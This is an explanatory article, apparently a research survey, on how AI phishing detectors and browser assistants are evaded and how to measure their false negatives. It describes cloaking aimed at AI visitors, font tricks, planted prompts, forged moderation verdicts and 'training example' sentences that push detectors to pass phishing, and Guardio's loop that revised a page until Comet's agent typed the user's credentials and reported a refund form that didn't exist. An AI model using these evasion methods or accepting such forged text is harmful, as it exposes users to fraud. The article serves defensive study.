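LayerX asked eleven assistants whether the page was safe: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Dia, Fellou, Gemini, Genspark, Grok, Leo, Perplexity and Sigma. All eleven said it posed no security concern, and they often encouraged the user to follow the steps. Prompts written to help them find the trick made no difference. LayerX limits the finding to assistants that fetch and parse HTML without fully rendering the page.

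LayerX reported the problem to seven vendors in mid-December. Microsoft opened a case and, according to LayerX, was the only one to address the issue fully. Google gave the report high priority, then closed it in January 2026, saying the scenario relied too much on social engineering. Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the maker of Dia ruled it out of scope. Perplexity called it a known limitation of language models and noted that the user has to run the command by hand.

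These replies follow the rules of bug bounty programmes, which often exclude attacks that depend on persuading a person. The case still counts as a false negative, because the AI told a user who asked about a malicious page that it was safe.

Malwarebytes' *Researchers found font-rendering trick to hide malicious commands* (18 March 2026) advises users to paste the exact command into the assistant instead of asking about the page. This advice is sound for most pages, but text copied from LayerX's page would arrive as gibberish, because browsers copy the underlying characters, not the shapes displayed on screen. The user would have to retype the command. For the same reason, Chrome's check on copied commands would probably recognise nothing, and it wouldn't run at all if the victim typed the command straight into the terminal.

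The demonstration shows that the method works but doesn't measure a rate. LayerX, which sells browser security, built the page and tested only that one, so all eleven answers concern a single sample. It also reports no control run in which the assistants judged the same instructions in an ordinary font, and some might have called those safe too. The result is weak evidence about Chrome's automatic check, which doesn't rely on the model alone.

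### Cloaking

The font trick sends every visitor the same files, whereas a site that uses cloaking serves harmless content to scanners and malicious content to intended victims. *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) describes three common ways to tell them apart. The server can read the user agent, a line of text that the visiting software sends to identify itself. It can also compare the visitor's IP address with lists of data centres and security companies, or test whether the visitor runs JavaScript, which simple crawlers don't. IP addresses also reveal a rough location, so a scam aimed at one country can show everyone else an error page. Other sites show the harmful part only after a click, a solved puzzle or a delay of a few seconds.

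Phishing kits, which are ready-made packages for building phishing sites, commonly include code that filters visitors. In *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild*, Ousat, Tofighi and colleagues (2026) examined 1,300 kits collected between 2020 and 2023 and found code that identifies and redirects incoming traffic. An earlier analysis, cited by Nakano, Koide and Chiba (2025) in *PhishParrot*, found cloaking in 2,831 of 2,933 kits. The most common kinds checked the user agent and the IP address.

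Nakano and colleagues built a crawler that tries to get past these filters. PhishParrot makes a first visit, looks up similar sites that it has visited before, and gives a language model up to five successful and five failed visits as examples. The model proposes a browser, a country and a type of network, and the crawler visits again in that disguise. Over three weeks in March 2025 the researchers sent three crawlers to 32,487 suspicious addresses. The fixed crawler ran Chrome on Linux from an American cloud server, and another picked a user profile at random for each visit. They passed the results to three detectors, with these false negative rates:

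| Detector | What it examines | Fixed crawler | Random profile | PhishParrot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatPhishDetector | HTML and screenshot, with a language model | 38.1% | 32.0% | 5.0% |
| VisualPhishnet | Screenshot | 53.6% | 49.9% | 13.5% |
| StackModel | URL and HTML | 46.1% | 47.2% | 10.1% |

The same language-model detector was used in all three runs, and its FNR ranged from 5% to 38% depending on how the crawler presented itself. A developer who tested it only on saved phishing pages would miss this difference, because a phishing page can be saved only after someone has got past the cloaking.

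The table makes the size of the gap look more certain than it is. Cloaking explains missed phishing pages, but it doesn't explain why ChatPhishDetector also wrongly flagged 47.6% of the non-phishing addresses with the fixed crawler and only 10.4% with PhishParrot. StackModel's published accuracy with the fixed crawler (54.6%) is higher than both its detection rate and its rate of correct benign verdicts, which is impossible because accuracy is a weighted average of the two. The labels could also hide misses. Nakano and colleagues counted an address as phishing if at least five of the roughly 90 engines on the scanning service VirusTotal flagged it as malicious within a week, so a site that hid from those engines too would count as non-phishing, and failing to detect it would count as a correct verdict.

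As Bawa and colleagues argued, a model in the visitor's own browser avoids much of this. TechRound reports that Phiroze Parakh, an engineering director at Google, cited a steep rise in cloaking as a reason for putting AI in the browser. Cloaking can still weaken the verdict indirectly, because crawlers supply part of the browser's reputation data. Timing bypass is also still possible if the check runs only once.

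### Sites that single out AI visitors

An assistant that fetches the page itself is more exposed, because its request can look different from the user's. *OpenAI’s new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025), by the AI security company SPLX, describes a test with five invented job applicants, each with a résumé on a web page. For one of them, SPLX configured the server to send an inflated résumé to visitors whose user agent belonged to an AI tool. Atlas, fetching the pages in its retrieval mode, gave her 88 points out of 100 and ranked her first. When SPLX gave the same model the résumés that human visitors saw, she got 26 points and came last, while the other four scores stayed the same. A phishing site could use the same rule to send an assistant a harmless page, though SPLX didn't ask for safety verdicts in its test.

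Zychlinski did the reverse, showing people a harmless page of software documentation and AI agents a page that required a secret key. The attack worked on the coding tool Cursor with each of three models. This too was a small demonstration on an internal site, and Zychlinski left large-scale measurement to later work.

Whether a site can recognise an AI visitor depends on how the visitor loads its pages. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) placed unique strings in web pages and looked for them in chatbots' answers. It found that some chatbots fetch pages under their declared names, while others use the names of ordinary browsers and so evade rules based on the user agent. Agents that operate a real browser are even harder to recognise by name, but sites can detect them by their behaviour. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) recorded seven agents and 56 students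 booking flights, shopping and writing in a forum on a test site. Some agents pasted text instead of typing it, or jumped to a button without moving the mouse across the page. A classifier trained on such features detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's bot detection detected one.

Wang and colleagues wrote for site owners who want to control automated visitors, but a phishing site could collect the same behavioural signals. The site would have to let the agent act for a while first, so the signals are a poor basis for choosing the first page, though the site could use them to decide what appears next.

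Recent measurements show that many sites treat AI visitors differently, mainly by blocking them. According to *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026), Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default in July 2025, and over the next six months nearly seven times as many websites blocked AI crawlers as blocked search crawlers. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) reports that crawling triggered by a user's action grew more than fifteenfold during 2025, and that one large network now blocks agents by default on pages with advertisements on new domains. A blocked assistant has no evidence about the page, so whether the user gets a warning depends on how the developer handles missing evidence.

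Some sites contain instructions written for AI visitors. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl, added results from two internet-scanning services, and confirmed about 15,400 planted prompts. More than half were in HTTP headers, technical lines that a server sends before the page and a browser doesn't display. Most of the prompts with a clear purpose were meant to disrupt scrapers, protect content or expose bots. The search could find only what the sites had shown to those crawlers. When the researchers reloaded pages in January 2026, about a third of the prompts in ordinary page elements were gone. The content could have changed, or the sites could have shown the automated browser something else, so they rechecked pages by hand.

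None of these figures includes phishing sites that serve a harmless page to AI assistants. Blocking leaves traces in published rules and error messages, but someone can only find this kind of deception by visiting a site as both the assistant and the victim and comparing the results. Ordinary crawls are a poor substitute for real visits. *Beyond the Landing Page* (2026) cites a study in which an automated crawl missed 45% of the websites where 30 people had encountered fingerprinting (the collection of browser details to identify a visitor), even though it crawled the pages they had browsed.

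### Pages that never start the check

A scam page can also avoid the model altogether. Google designed Chrome's original check to run only on pages with specific signs of a tech-support scam, such as use of the keyboard lock. A page without the keyboard lock may catch fewer people because it has one less way to trap them, but it can still show a fake virus alert and a telephone number.

Such evasion doesn't show up in the model's FNR. Suppose, with invented figures, that 600 of 1,000 scam pages use the keyboard lock and so reach the model, which flags 540 and misses 60. Its FNR is 10%. If nothing else in the browser catches the other 400 pages, the browser's FNR is 46%. If half of the 600 pages then drop the keyboard lock, the model receives 300, flags 270 and misses 30. Its FNR is still 10%, but the browser's rises to 73%.

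The developer's records would show half as many detected scams as before, which could be mistaken for a drop in crime. The model's FNR might even fall if the scammers who keep the keyboard lock also write the most obvious scam pages.

A cloaked page or one with a deceptive font leaves a different record, because the model runs and returns "benign", so the page appears among those it has judged. A reviewer who later checks that verdict against the stored text will probably confirm the mistake, because the stored text is harmless. Like pages that use timing bypass, these pages still belong to the unjudged share (1 − g) in the formula from the first section.

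### Adding a screenshot

Giving the model a screenshot as well as the HTML should work against LayerX's page, because the screenshot would contain the instructions in plain English. A screenshot also captures text that a script has drawn on a canvas, and it lets the model detect when a long harmless passage in the source doesn't appear on the screen.

A screenshot doesn't help against cloaking, because it shows the same harmless page that the site served to the check. It also usually covers only one part of the page at one moment, so it may miss a form that is further down or appears after a click. Pages that don't trigger the check don't get a screenshot at all.

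An attacker can also manipulate the model through the screenshot, as Koide and colleagues showed with nearly invisible text. Unit 42 points out that some AI tools can use optical character recognition (OCR), which converts images of text into text, to read what the advertisement scam drew on a canvas. Plain text extracted from the page isn't a safer fallback. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing real planted prompts, and compliance reached 8% with plain text but only 0.2% to 1.1% when the input kept the page's structure. Markup that shows where text came from apparently helps a model treat it as page content.

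The other drawback is delay. With the fixed crawler in the PhishParrot experiment, ChatPhishDetector took about 20 seconds to visit and classify each address, which is too long for a browser check. VisualPhishnet, which compares screenshots using a small neural network, took 5.6 seconds, and StackModel, which uses no screenshot, took 5.0. Most of the delay therefore seems to come from the large model rather than the screenshot.

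### Comparing the source with the rendered page

A more targeted approach is to compare the text in the source with the text on the screen and treat a large difference as suspicious. Murray's PhantomLint is the version with published error rates. It first looks for phrases resembling known prompts. For each suspicious passage, it renders the area of the page that the passage occupies as an image, reads the image with OCR, and lists the source words that are missing. Because it checks only the rendered result, it doesn't have to identify the attacker's hiding method.

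The tool found the hidden prompt in all 26 documents that Murray constructed, including ten HTML pages, and in all 113 real documents with hidden prompts. It raised no alarm on six documents whose prompts were visible. But Murray had collected most of the real documents by searching for phrases much like those on the tool's list, so the perfect score is weak evidence that the tool would catch prompts worded differently. It raised three false alarms on 3,257 papers accepted at a machine-learning conference, a rate of 0.092%. OCR errors caused all three, two from non-English characters and one from very small print. Web pages contain far more legitimate hidden text than conference papers, so the rate on ordinary websites could be considerably higher.

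PhantomLint would probably miss LayerX's page at the first step, as it would a hidden newsletter, because neither fan fiction nor gibberish resembles a known prompt. Murray did test a malicious font, but it drew every letter as a blank to hide a prompt. PhantomLint also searches for text that only the model reads, whereas the danger on LayerX's page is text that only the visitor reads. Searching for text the model doesn't read would produce many harmless matches, because any logo or banner with lettering contains words that are absent from the source.

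LayerX recommends comparing the page's full source text with the text on screen, inspecting the font file for abnormal letter shapes, and raising the risk score when the source looks benign but the screen shows commands to run. The last condition should reduce false alarms from logos and menus, but LayerX gives no error rates for these measures. Speed is also a problem, since PhantomLint averaged 44 seconds per document on the mostly short real documents and 68 seconds on the conference papers, using a 2021 laptop.

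LayerX's simplest suggestion is that an assistant that can't render a page or analyse its fonts should not tell the user that the page is safe. This doesn't require comparing the rendered page with its underlying text. If the assistant instead says that it could read only the underlying text, the page still gets through and counts as a false negative, but a user who was suspicious enough to ask stays suspicious.

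## Pages revised against the detector until they pass

In the experiments on planted text and hidden content, researchers prepared pages in advance and tested them without revising them. A real attacker can open a draft page in the browser that the victims use, revise it until no warning appears, and only then send out the link. The success rates that Koide and colleagues report don't account for such revisions.

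An attacker can revise a page on a private test site until it passes the detector and only then publish it, so the short life of malicious sites doesn't limit this method much.

### What the attacker can see

How quickly an attacker gets a page past the detector depends partly on what the detector reveals. With Chrome's automatic check, the attacker sees only whether a warning appears and which of two levels it is. A switch from the red screen to the milder pop-up shows that the last revision helped, but a smaller improvement that leaves the warning unchanged looks the same as no improvement.

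Some detectors return a score. If a revision lowers it from 0.93 to 0.85, the attacker can keep that revision and build on it, even though the detector still flags the page. Reasons can be even more useful because they show the attacker what to fix. For example, an assistant might list a generic greeting and a mismatched address as warning signs.

*Same Attack, Different Judge* directly compares attacks that use a model's scores with attacks that use only its decisions, though it tests harmful requests to a chatbot rather than phishing. The researchers tested JEV, a model from TypeSafe AI that answers predefined questions with probabilities instead of text, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. An automated search added phrases to each of 50 blocked requests and kept those that helped, with at most eight queries per request. With access to the probabilities, the search got 5 requests past JEV and 11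 past GPT-6 Astra. With only the decisions, it got 4 past JEV and 14 past GPT-6 Astra. Differences this small could be due to chance. Against JEV, successful searches needed a median of four queries with the probabilities and six without them.

Using fewer queries matters if each one carries a risk. Every draft an attacker opens in Chrome may give Google data about the page and its domain, so a careful attacker would probably test on throwaway domains. Testing against a detector that runs entirely on the attacker's own computer doesn't carry this risk.

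### Guardio's test on Comet

Browser agents can reveal their reasoning as well as their verdicts. In *AgenticBlabbering* (March 2026), the browser security company Guardio describes how it used the reasoning of Perplexity's AI browser, Comet, to build a phishing page that Comet accepted. Comet's agent works through a built-in extension that exchanges messages with a model on Perplexity's servers, and Guardio intercepted these messages on its own machine. They contained the agent's screenshots, its commands (such as clicking, typing or reading the page) and its reasoning about what looked suspicious or safe, in more detail than the user sees in the chat window.

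The test used a refund scam, in which a user asks Comet to log in to a pet shop's site and submit a refund form. Guardio began with a crude login page so that Comet would reject it and give reasons. A second AI program, the reviser, read those reasons and the page's code, rewrote the page, and gave it to Comet again with the same user request.

Comet judged the first version from a screenshot and warned that it looked like phishing. The reviser gave the page a more professional design and removed a banner assuring visitors that their information was safe. Comet's second warning was calmer and concerned generic details and a login process typical of phishing, so the reviser added a personal greeting and more signs of a real business. In the third round Comet also read the page's text, and its objections included a notice about a login from a new device. The reviser removed the notice and toned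 down the mix of urgency and reassurance. On the fourth attempt Comet raised no meaningful concerns. It entered the user's credentials and reported submitting a refund form that didn't exist. The run took less than four minutes.

The reviser removed some of the content scammers normally use to frighten people. This page could work without it, because the user had already asked for the refund and the agent did the typing.

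Guardio describes the reviser as a simple AI agent that rewrote code, and nothing suggests that Comet's model changed during the run. An attacker could therefore copy the method without training a neural network. The Hacker News reports that Guardio fed Comet's messages into a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks that train against each other, but Guardio only compares its loop to one.

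The experiment shows that such a loop can succeed quickly, but it doesn't give a success rate. Guardio reports one scenario, one wording of the user's request and one successful run. It doesn't report whether Comet accepted the final page a second time, or on another user's computer. It also doesn't report a comparison in which the reviser saw only Comet's visible warnings. Those warnings seem to have included several of the objections in the intercepted reasoning, so it is unclear how much the reasoning added.

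Guardio advises vendors to make agents stop without explaining exactly why. The chatbot comparison suggests that hiding feedback may slow an attacker without stopping the attack, though that comparison concerned scores, not reasons. But honest users may be more likely to override a warning that gives no explanation.

### One page for every user

Guardio claims that once a page works on Comet, it works on everyone who relies on the same agent. There is good reason to expect something close to this, because users of the same browser share one model, one set of developer instructions and usually one threshold. When they open the same page, the model receives nearly the same input and will mostly return the same verdict. By contrast, an attacker who has fooled one person knows little about the next, because people differ in what they find convincing.

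A page that passes an attacker's tests may still fail later. An agent's decision also depends on what the user asked for, which Guardio kept constant, and vendors update their models and blocklists. Language models can also vary from one run to the next. *Same Attack, Different Judge* resubmitted unaltered emails and found that GPT-6 Astra changed its verdict in 4% of comparisons, while JEV never did. An attacker can allow for this variation by testing the finished page several times.

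Shared verdicts also affect how many people a given FNR exposes. Suppose a browser flags 95 of 100 phishing pages, and each flagged page draws 50 visits. The attackers know which five pages pass and send 5,000 people to each of them. The FNR counted by page is 5%, but 25,000 of the 29,750 visits, or 84%, happen without a warning.

### PhishLang before and after its repairs

*PhishLang*, a paper by Saha Roy and Nilizadeh for the NDSS security conference in February 2026, tests a detector against a search that uses the detector's score to guide changes to a page, and then repairs the detector. The detector, also called PhishLang, is a browser extension that runs MobileBERT, a small language model, on the user's computer. A parser extracts the parts of a page's HTML that matter most, such as forms, links and scripts, and the model classifies the result.

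The 16 evasions came from *Raze to the Ground* (2023), by Montaruli, Demetrio and colleagues. Each changes the HTML while keeping the page's appearance and function. Some add hidden links that make the page resemble an ordinary site, while others disguise where a link leads or encode a script. Saha Roy and Nilizadeh used 15 of them, leaving out the fake-icon evasion because PhishLang's parser ignores site icons.

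The search had 35 queries for each of 6,725 phishing pages. It first tried changes that work only once and kept those that lowered the phishing score. It then used the remaining queries on repeatable changes, such as adding more links, and kept the best version after each round. The table gives the number of pages PhishLang missed, with the FNR in brackets.

| Type of phishing page | Pages | Missed before repairs | Missed after repairs |
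|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 5,734 | 648 (11.3%) | 37 (0.6%) |
| Behaviour-based JavaScript evasion | 198 | 73 (36.9%) | 29 (14.6%) |
| Clickjacking | 485 | 91 (18.8%) | 14 (2.9%) |
| Page structure altered by scripts | 101 | 45 (44.6%) | 3 (3.0%) |
| Encoded text | 207 | 42 (20.3%) | 8 (3.9%) |
| All | 6,725 | 899 (13.4%) | 91 (1.4%) |

The overall detection rate under attack therefore rose from 86.6% to 98.6%. The original model had detected about 96% in an ordinary test without the search.

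Some repairs changed the parser, which now skips elements that the code marks as hidden, checks where forms and links lead, and decodes scripts before the model reads them. Ten of the 15 evasions stopped working after parser changes. Saha Roy and Nilizadeh also retrained the model on altered pages, mainly for evasions that the parser couldn't handle safely. For example, ignoring every script that disables a button could break legitimate forms. The five evasions that still worked had miss rates of 0.6% to 1.7%.

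A parser change can block a hiding method regardless of what the attacker hides with it. The published changes check for the "hidden" attribute and one style setting that stops an element from being displayed. But other methods on Murray's list, such as placing text off-screen, would presumably still work.

Saha Roy and Nilizadeh report no test of the retrained model on kinds of evasion it hadn't seen in training. For the weakest category, scripts that evade detection through their behaviour, they collected 411 more pages, altered them with the same search and retrained the model again. Detection in that category rose to 97.2%, but the kinds of evasion were still the same. The retrained model also flagged more live sites than before, though presumably nobody had revised those sites to evade PhishLang.

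It is also unclear whether the researchers used separate sets of altered pages for retraining and retesting. If the sets overlapped, the 1.4% would be too optimistic. PhishLang is open source, and its developers plan to release future retrained models the same way, so an attacker could repeat the search privately against each new version.

### Rewriting compared with inserting words

PhishLang's evasions leave the wording of the scam largely intact. An attacker can instead have a language model rewrite it, and the best comparison of rewriting with simple insertion comes from research on phishing emails. In *Evaluating Adversarial LLM Rewriting Attacks Against NLP-Based Phishing Detectors*, a 2026 student poster from Washington State University, Liu and Stirewalt attacked a detector based on DistilBERT, another small language model. They either inserted harmless words such as "meeting" and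 "thanks" or had a language model rewrite the phishing email as a polished professional message.

| Change to the phishing email | Detection rate | FNR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless words at the end | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| Harmless words at the start | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| Rewritten by a language model | 88.0% | 12.0% |

Rewriting the message caused about three times as many misses as inserting a few words at the start. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of phishing written with language models, rewriting works because it separates the aim of the message from the cues that usually expose it. A detector that relies on clumsy or urgent phrasing loses that evidence when the message is rewritten, but keeps it when a few words are inserted.

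*Phishing Detection in the Gen-AI Era* (2025) also found that rephrasing phishing emails lowered the performance of every detector it tested. The drop was larger when the prompt for the rewriting model included examples. Detectors based on large language models lost comparatively little performance, so the 12% may overstate the risk for the larger models that browsers now use.

These rates don't carry over directly to web pages. Rewriting the text of a fake login page leaves its domain and password form unchanged, and a detector can use both. A smoother message may also persuade fewer people, and *SoK* notes that few studies measure whether recipients click, disclose information or pay. On the other hand, the poster reports no feedback from the detector to the rewriting model, while Guardio's reviser had it and could change the whole page.

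### The chance of success in repeated tries

Even an attacker who learns nothing from failure benefits from trying again. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance that all k of them fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.1 and k = 10, this is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. A detector that stops nine out of ten single attempts would fail against about two thirds of attackers who each make ten attempts.

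Real tries are rarely independent. Ten revisions of one page may share a domain, a brand and a password form, and if the detector relies on the domain, all ten are likely to fail together. In the extreme case, 10% of pages pass on every try and 90% never pass, so the success rate is 10% after one try and still 10% after ten. In a milder case, half the pages have an 18% chance on each try and the other half have a 2% chance. The average is again 10%, but about 52% of pages pass within ten tries, compared with 65% if every page had a 10% chance on each independent try. For the same average, differences between pages always lower the share that pass within ten tries, because extra tries add little on easy pages and hard pages remain unlikely to pass on each try.

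If the attacker learns from each rejection what to fix, later tries are more likely to pass than the first, and a formula based on the first-try rate underestimates the chance that a page eventually passes. The defender may learn too, for instance by blocking the domain after several suspicious drafts.

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested repeated attempts to fool a language model using simulated security alerts, not web pages. The attacker saw only the verdict and wrote cover stories to make the model dismiss the alert. It succeeded in 22% of cases on the first try and in 56% within eight tries. Eight independent tries at 22% would have succeeded in about 86% of cases, so some cases were apparently much harder than others.

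### Why a weak search gives only a lower bound

Running the repeated tries avoids having to assume they are independent, but the result then depends on how good the tries are. *Same Attack, Different Judge* also used its search on phishing emails, again with at most eight queries per email and a pool of nine phrases. The search succeeded on 6–7 of 50 emails against JEV (12–14%) and on 13–20 of 50 against GPT-6 Astra (26–40%). The ranges presumably cover the runs with and without access to probabilities.

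The best fixed attack in the same study, a combination of forged verdicts, used no feedback. It got about 18 of the 62 emails that JEV had flagged in the clean run past JEV (29%), and about 21 of the 64 that GPT-6 Astra had flagged past GPT-6 Astra (33%). The fixed attack succeeded about twice as often as the adaptive search against JEV, and its rate against GPT-6 Astra was in the middle of the search's range.

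The comparison is rough because the samples differ. In the chatbot test, the researchers chose the 50 blocked requests closest to the threshold, which should be the easiest to get through. If they selected the emails the same way, the search had an advantage and still did worse against JEV.

The likely reason is that the pool contained only sentences, so the search could not find the machine-readable forgeries that worked best. An attacker who knows both methods can do at least as well as the better one. The search's 12–14% is therefore only a lower bound on what an adaptive attacker could achieve against JEV.

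Some of the successes against GPT-6 Astra may also have come from variation in its verdicts on the same email. If every email had the same 4% chance of a changed verdict on each check, and the checks were independent, the formula gives a 28% chance of at least one change in eight checks of an unaltered email. The true figure is probably lower, because the changes probably cluster on a few borderline emails. A control run that resubmitted each unaltered email eight times would show how much of the result is due to the phrases.

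### Stronger searches

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed that weak tests can greatly understate how often attacks succeed. The researchers tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and against attempts to make chatbots produce harmful content. The original papers had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of them. Using attacks suited to each defence and a lot of computing power, the researchers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Their methods included automated searches, reinforcement learning and a contest with more than 500 participants.

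Four of the defences were separate detectors that look for planted instructions. An automated search with access to each detector's decision and confidence score succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% against the fourth, PIGuard. Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary office notes, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also flag many harmless ones. These percentages don't transfer to browsers because the tests covered attacks on AI assistants and agents, not phishing verdicts.

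Like InjectDefuser, the older defence Spotlighting uses special markers to help the model tell trusted text from untrusted text. Fixed attacks from a standard benchmark succeeded against Spotlighting as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. InjectDefuser's low rate for GPT-5 might rise in the same way, though its brand lookup gives the model evidence that Spotlighting doesn't provide.

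Nasr and colleagues also found that training on a fixed set of attacks gave little protection against new ones. In image recognition, effective training generated new attacks against the model as it learned. PhishLang's retraining, as Saha Roy and Nilizadeh describe it, seems closer to training on a fixed set, because the search had produced the altered pages by attacking an earlier version of the model.

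Even a strong automated search gives only a lower bound on how often attacks can succeed. On a selected set of scenarios, the search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded in every scenario. Nasr and colleagues write that a test can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken". Detectors stop some unsophisticated attacks, so the researchers still recommend them as one layer of defense.

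Another layer of defense limits what the model may decide. In Canale's complete system, fixed rules sent the highest-risk alerts straight to human analysts and restricted which of the others the model could dismiss. This left the adaptive attacker seven cases to target, and it got none of them dismissed. Seven cases are too few to rule out a true success rate of about a third. Chrome's use of domain reputation is a similar safeguard, because an attacker can't improve a domain's reputation by rewording the page.

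## Measuring false negatives under attack in a controlled test

A controlled test compares a clean run with a run under attack. Small choices in the procedure can change the result by 20 points or more.

### Running the test

The full procedure has six steps:

1. Fix the model version, the prompt and the threshold, and decide how to count a sample when the detector gives no usable answer.
2. Run the malicious samples clean to get the detection rate (TPR).
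3. Run them clean again to see how many verdicts change without any attack.
4. Run the same samples with the attacker's text added.
5. Check that each altered sample would still harm a user.
6. Run benign samples to get the false positive rate (FPR).

The detection threshold can matter more than the model. *Same Attack, Different Judge* used a threshold of 0.5 for most systems in its test of detecting planted instructions. At that setting, Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier that Meta built for this job, would have flagged none of them, and half of its scores were 0.002 or lower. With a much lower threshold, its larger version detected nearly two thirds. Testers who adjust the threshold should use separate samples, because fitting it to the test samples makes the detector look better than it is.

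Missing answers can make systems appear to differ when they don't. In one part of the same study, the researchers had a language model translate harmful requests into Chinese, and it silently refused 43% of them. The first results suggested that the translated requests got past JEV 8% of the time and past the comparison language models 23–38% of the time. The gap disappeared once the researchers had all the translations.

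The clean and attacked runs also need the same number of tries per sample, because each extra try gives the model another chance to fail. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows this effect in chatbots. In an earlier evaluation, Meta's Llama 2 7B complied with 31% of 160 harmful requests when asked once. Chouldechova and colleagues made the same requests 50 times each, with no attack but with the randomness of the model's answers turned up, and it complied at least once with 83% of them. The two groups judged the answers somewhat differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. If a phishing test allows ten attempts per page under attack and counts any success, the clean run needs ten attempts as well.

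Step 5 is easy to skip, but if the added text breaks the password form, the page can no longer steal anything and "benign" may be the right verdict. A tester can submit a dummy password and compare screenshots from before and after the change. The labels on the original samples need checking too. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that a published test had labelled as violations of OpenAI's rules on political activities, and judged only one to be a clear violation.

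The benign samples should include legitimate pages that resemble the attack, such as real security-training sites. A detector that flags every mention of training would do well in step 4 but annoy users with false alarms.

### Combining the detection rate and the attack success rate

*Same Attack, Different Judge* calculates its attack success rate (ASR) only over the samples that a system flagged in the clean run, because an attack can't cause a miss that would have happened anyway. This is a sensible way to measure the effect of the added text, but the ASR isn't the false negative rate (FNR), because it leaves out every malicious sample that the detector missed in the clean run.

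The FNR under attack follows from counting what the detector still flags. In the clean run it flags a share TPR of the malicious samples. The attack gets a share ASR of these through, which leaves TPR × (1 − ASR) flagged. The detector missed the remaining 1 − TPR in the clean run, but the added text may look suspicious and cause it to flag some of them. If r is the share of clean misses that it now flags, this adds (1 − TPR) × r. All other malicious samples get through:

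FNR under attack = 1 − TPR(1 − ASR) − (1 − TPR)r

This is the earlier formula when every sample reaches the model (g = 1). The ordinary miss rate m is 1 − TPR, and the net effect of manipulation d is TPR × ASR − (1 − TPR)r.

The value of r can range from zero to one. When the researchers added a sentence calling the input a training example, the share of planted instructions that Prompt Guard 2 flagged rose from 66% to 100%, so r was 1. A classifier trained to find text that refers to the input apparently treats such a sentence as a sign of attack. Studies that calculate ASR only over flagged samples often don't report r. Setting r to zero gives the highest FNR consistent with the published TPR and ASR.

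### The test on 100 phishing emails

*Same Attack, Different Judge* tested phishing detection on emails, so its phishing rates don't describe web pages, but it reports the clean and attacked runs separately, as the formula requires. The researchers drew 100 phishing emails and 100 legitimate ones from a public collection of 18,650 messages. They sent the same emails to JEV, to five language models (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and three versions of GLM), and to Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta. They recorded each system's version and counted an email as phishing if the system gave it a probability of at least 0.5, a threshold they didn't adjust to suit their own emails. The service they used to access the language models didn't provide the models' internal probabilities, so each model had to write a probability in its answer. The researchers think this may have made the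 language models look less robust than they are.

They then tried 18 ways of adding text to the phishing emails. Forged verdicts in extra fields beside the email worked best against JEV. Of the emails JEV had flagged, 19% got past it with a set of fields imitating a moderation result, 24% with a forged result from an upstream moderation service, and 29% with both. Fields that gave a verdict on the email, such as a passed spam check or a threat level of "none", succeeded 10–13% of the time, while fields that claimed only an administrator's approval or imitated a system message succeeded 3–5% of the time. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, notes from a supposed administrator worked far better, possibly because they also vouched for the log entry.

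When JEV moderated messages to a chatbot, the same kinds of forgery got no harmful requests past it. The researchers suggest that moderation gives JEV a clear rule to check, whereas identifying a phishing email requires weighing its sender, links, urgency and tone together. Developers therefore can't assume that a detector that resists forgeries on one task will resist them on another.

The table combines the clean rates with the results under attack. The last column is calculated from the formula with r set to zero, because the study gives no value of r for phishing emails.

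| System | Attack | TPR, clean | FPR, clean | ASR | FNR under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | Combined forgery | 62% | 0% | 29% | 56% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Combined forgery | 64% | 0% | 33% | 57% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Combined forgery | 61% | 0% | 28% | 56% |
| Three GLM models | Combined forgery | 77–81% | 0–1% | 8–11% | 25–31% |
| Llama Guard 3 | "Training example" sentence | 52% | 10% | 62% | 80% |

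For GPT-6 Astra, the false negative rate under attack is 1 − 0.64 × (1 − 0.33) = 0.57. It missed 36 of the 100 emails in the clean run, and the forgery got about 21 of the other 64 through. Most of its 57 misses were therefore emails it also missed without the attack. For Llama Guard 3, the rate is 1 − 0.52 × (1 − 0.62) = 0.80, with 48 misses in the clean run and about 32 more caused by the attack.

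Setting r to zero could make these rates too high. If the forgery had led GPT-6 Astra to flag a quarter of the emails it missed in the clean run (r = 25%), its FNR would be 48%. If r were about 59%, its FNR would be the same as in the clean run.

The Llama Guard figure comes from a different attack than the others, a single sentence describing the email as a training example. That sentence had no effect on JEV and reached at most 28% against the language models. The table shows that one sentence can badly weaken Llama Guard 3, but it doesn't compare the five rows under the same attack. The 62% is also the highest result in the study, and the highest of many measured rates tends to be somewhat too high because chance helps determine which one is highest. Choosing the attack on half of the emails and measuring it on the other half would avoid this.

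It is less clear that these attacks would work in a real mailbox. The combined forgery places its fields next to the email in the data the detector receives. An attacker normally writes only the email, so they would have to put the fields inside it, where the recipient might see them. A visible sentence calling the message a training example would also warn the recipient. An attacker could hide either text, but the researchers measured only the systems' verdicts, not what a recipient would see or do. The test therefore covers steps 1 to 4 and step 6 much better than step 5.

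### Verdicts that change without an attack

Step 3 measures how often verdicts change when the input stays the same. In the email study, the researchers sent each unaltered email to every system twice more, and JEV and Llama Guard 3 never changed a verdict. The paper gives the rate of changed verdicts for the language models as 4.0–8.6%, but its detailed results show 1.5–5.2% for emails and 4.8–8.6% for chatbot moderation.

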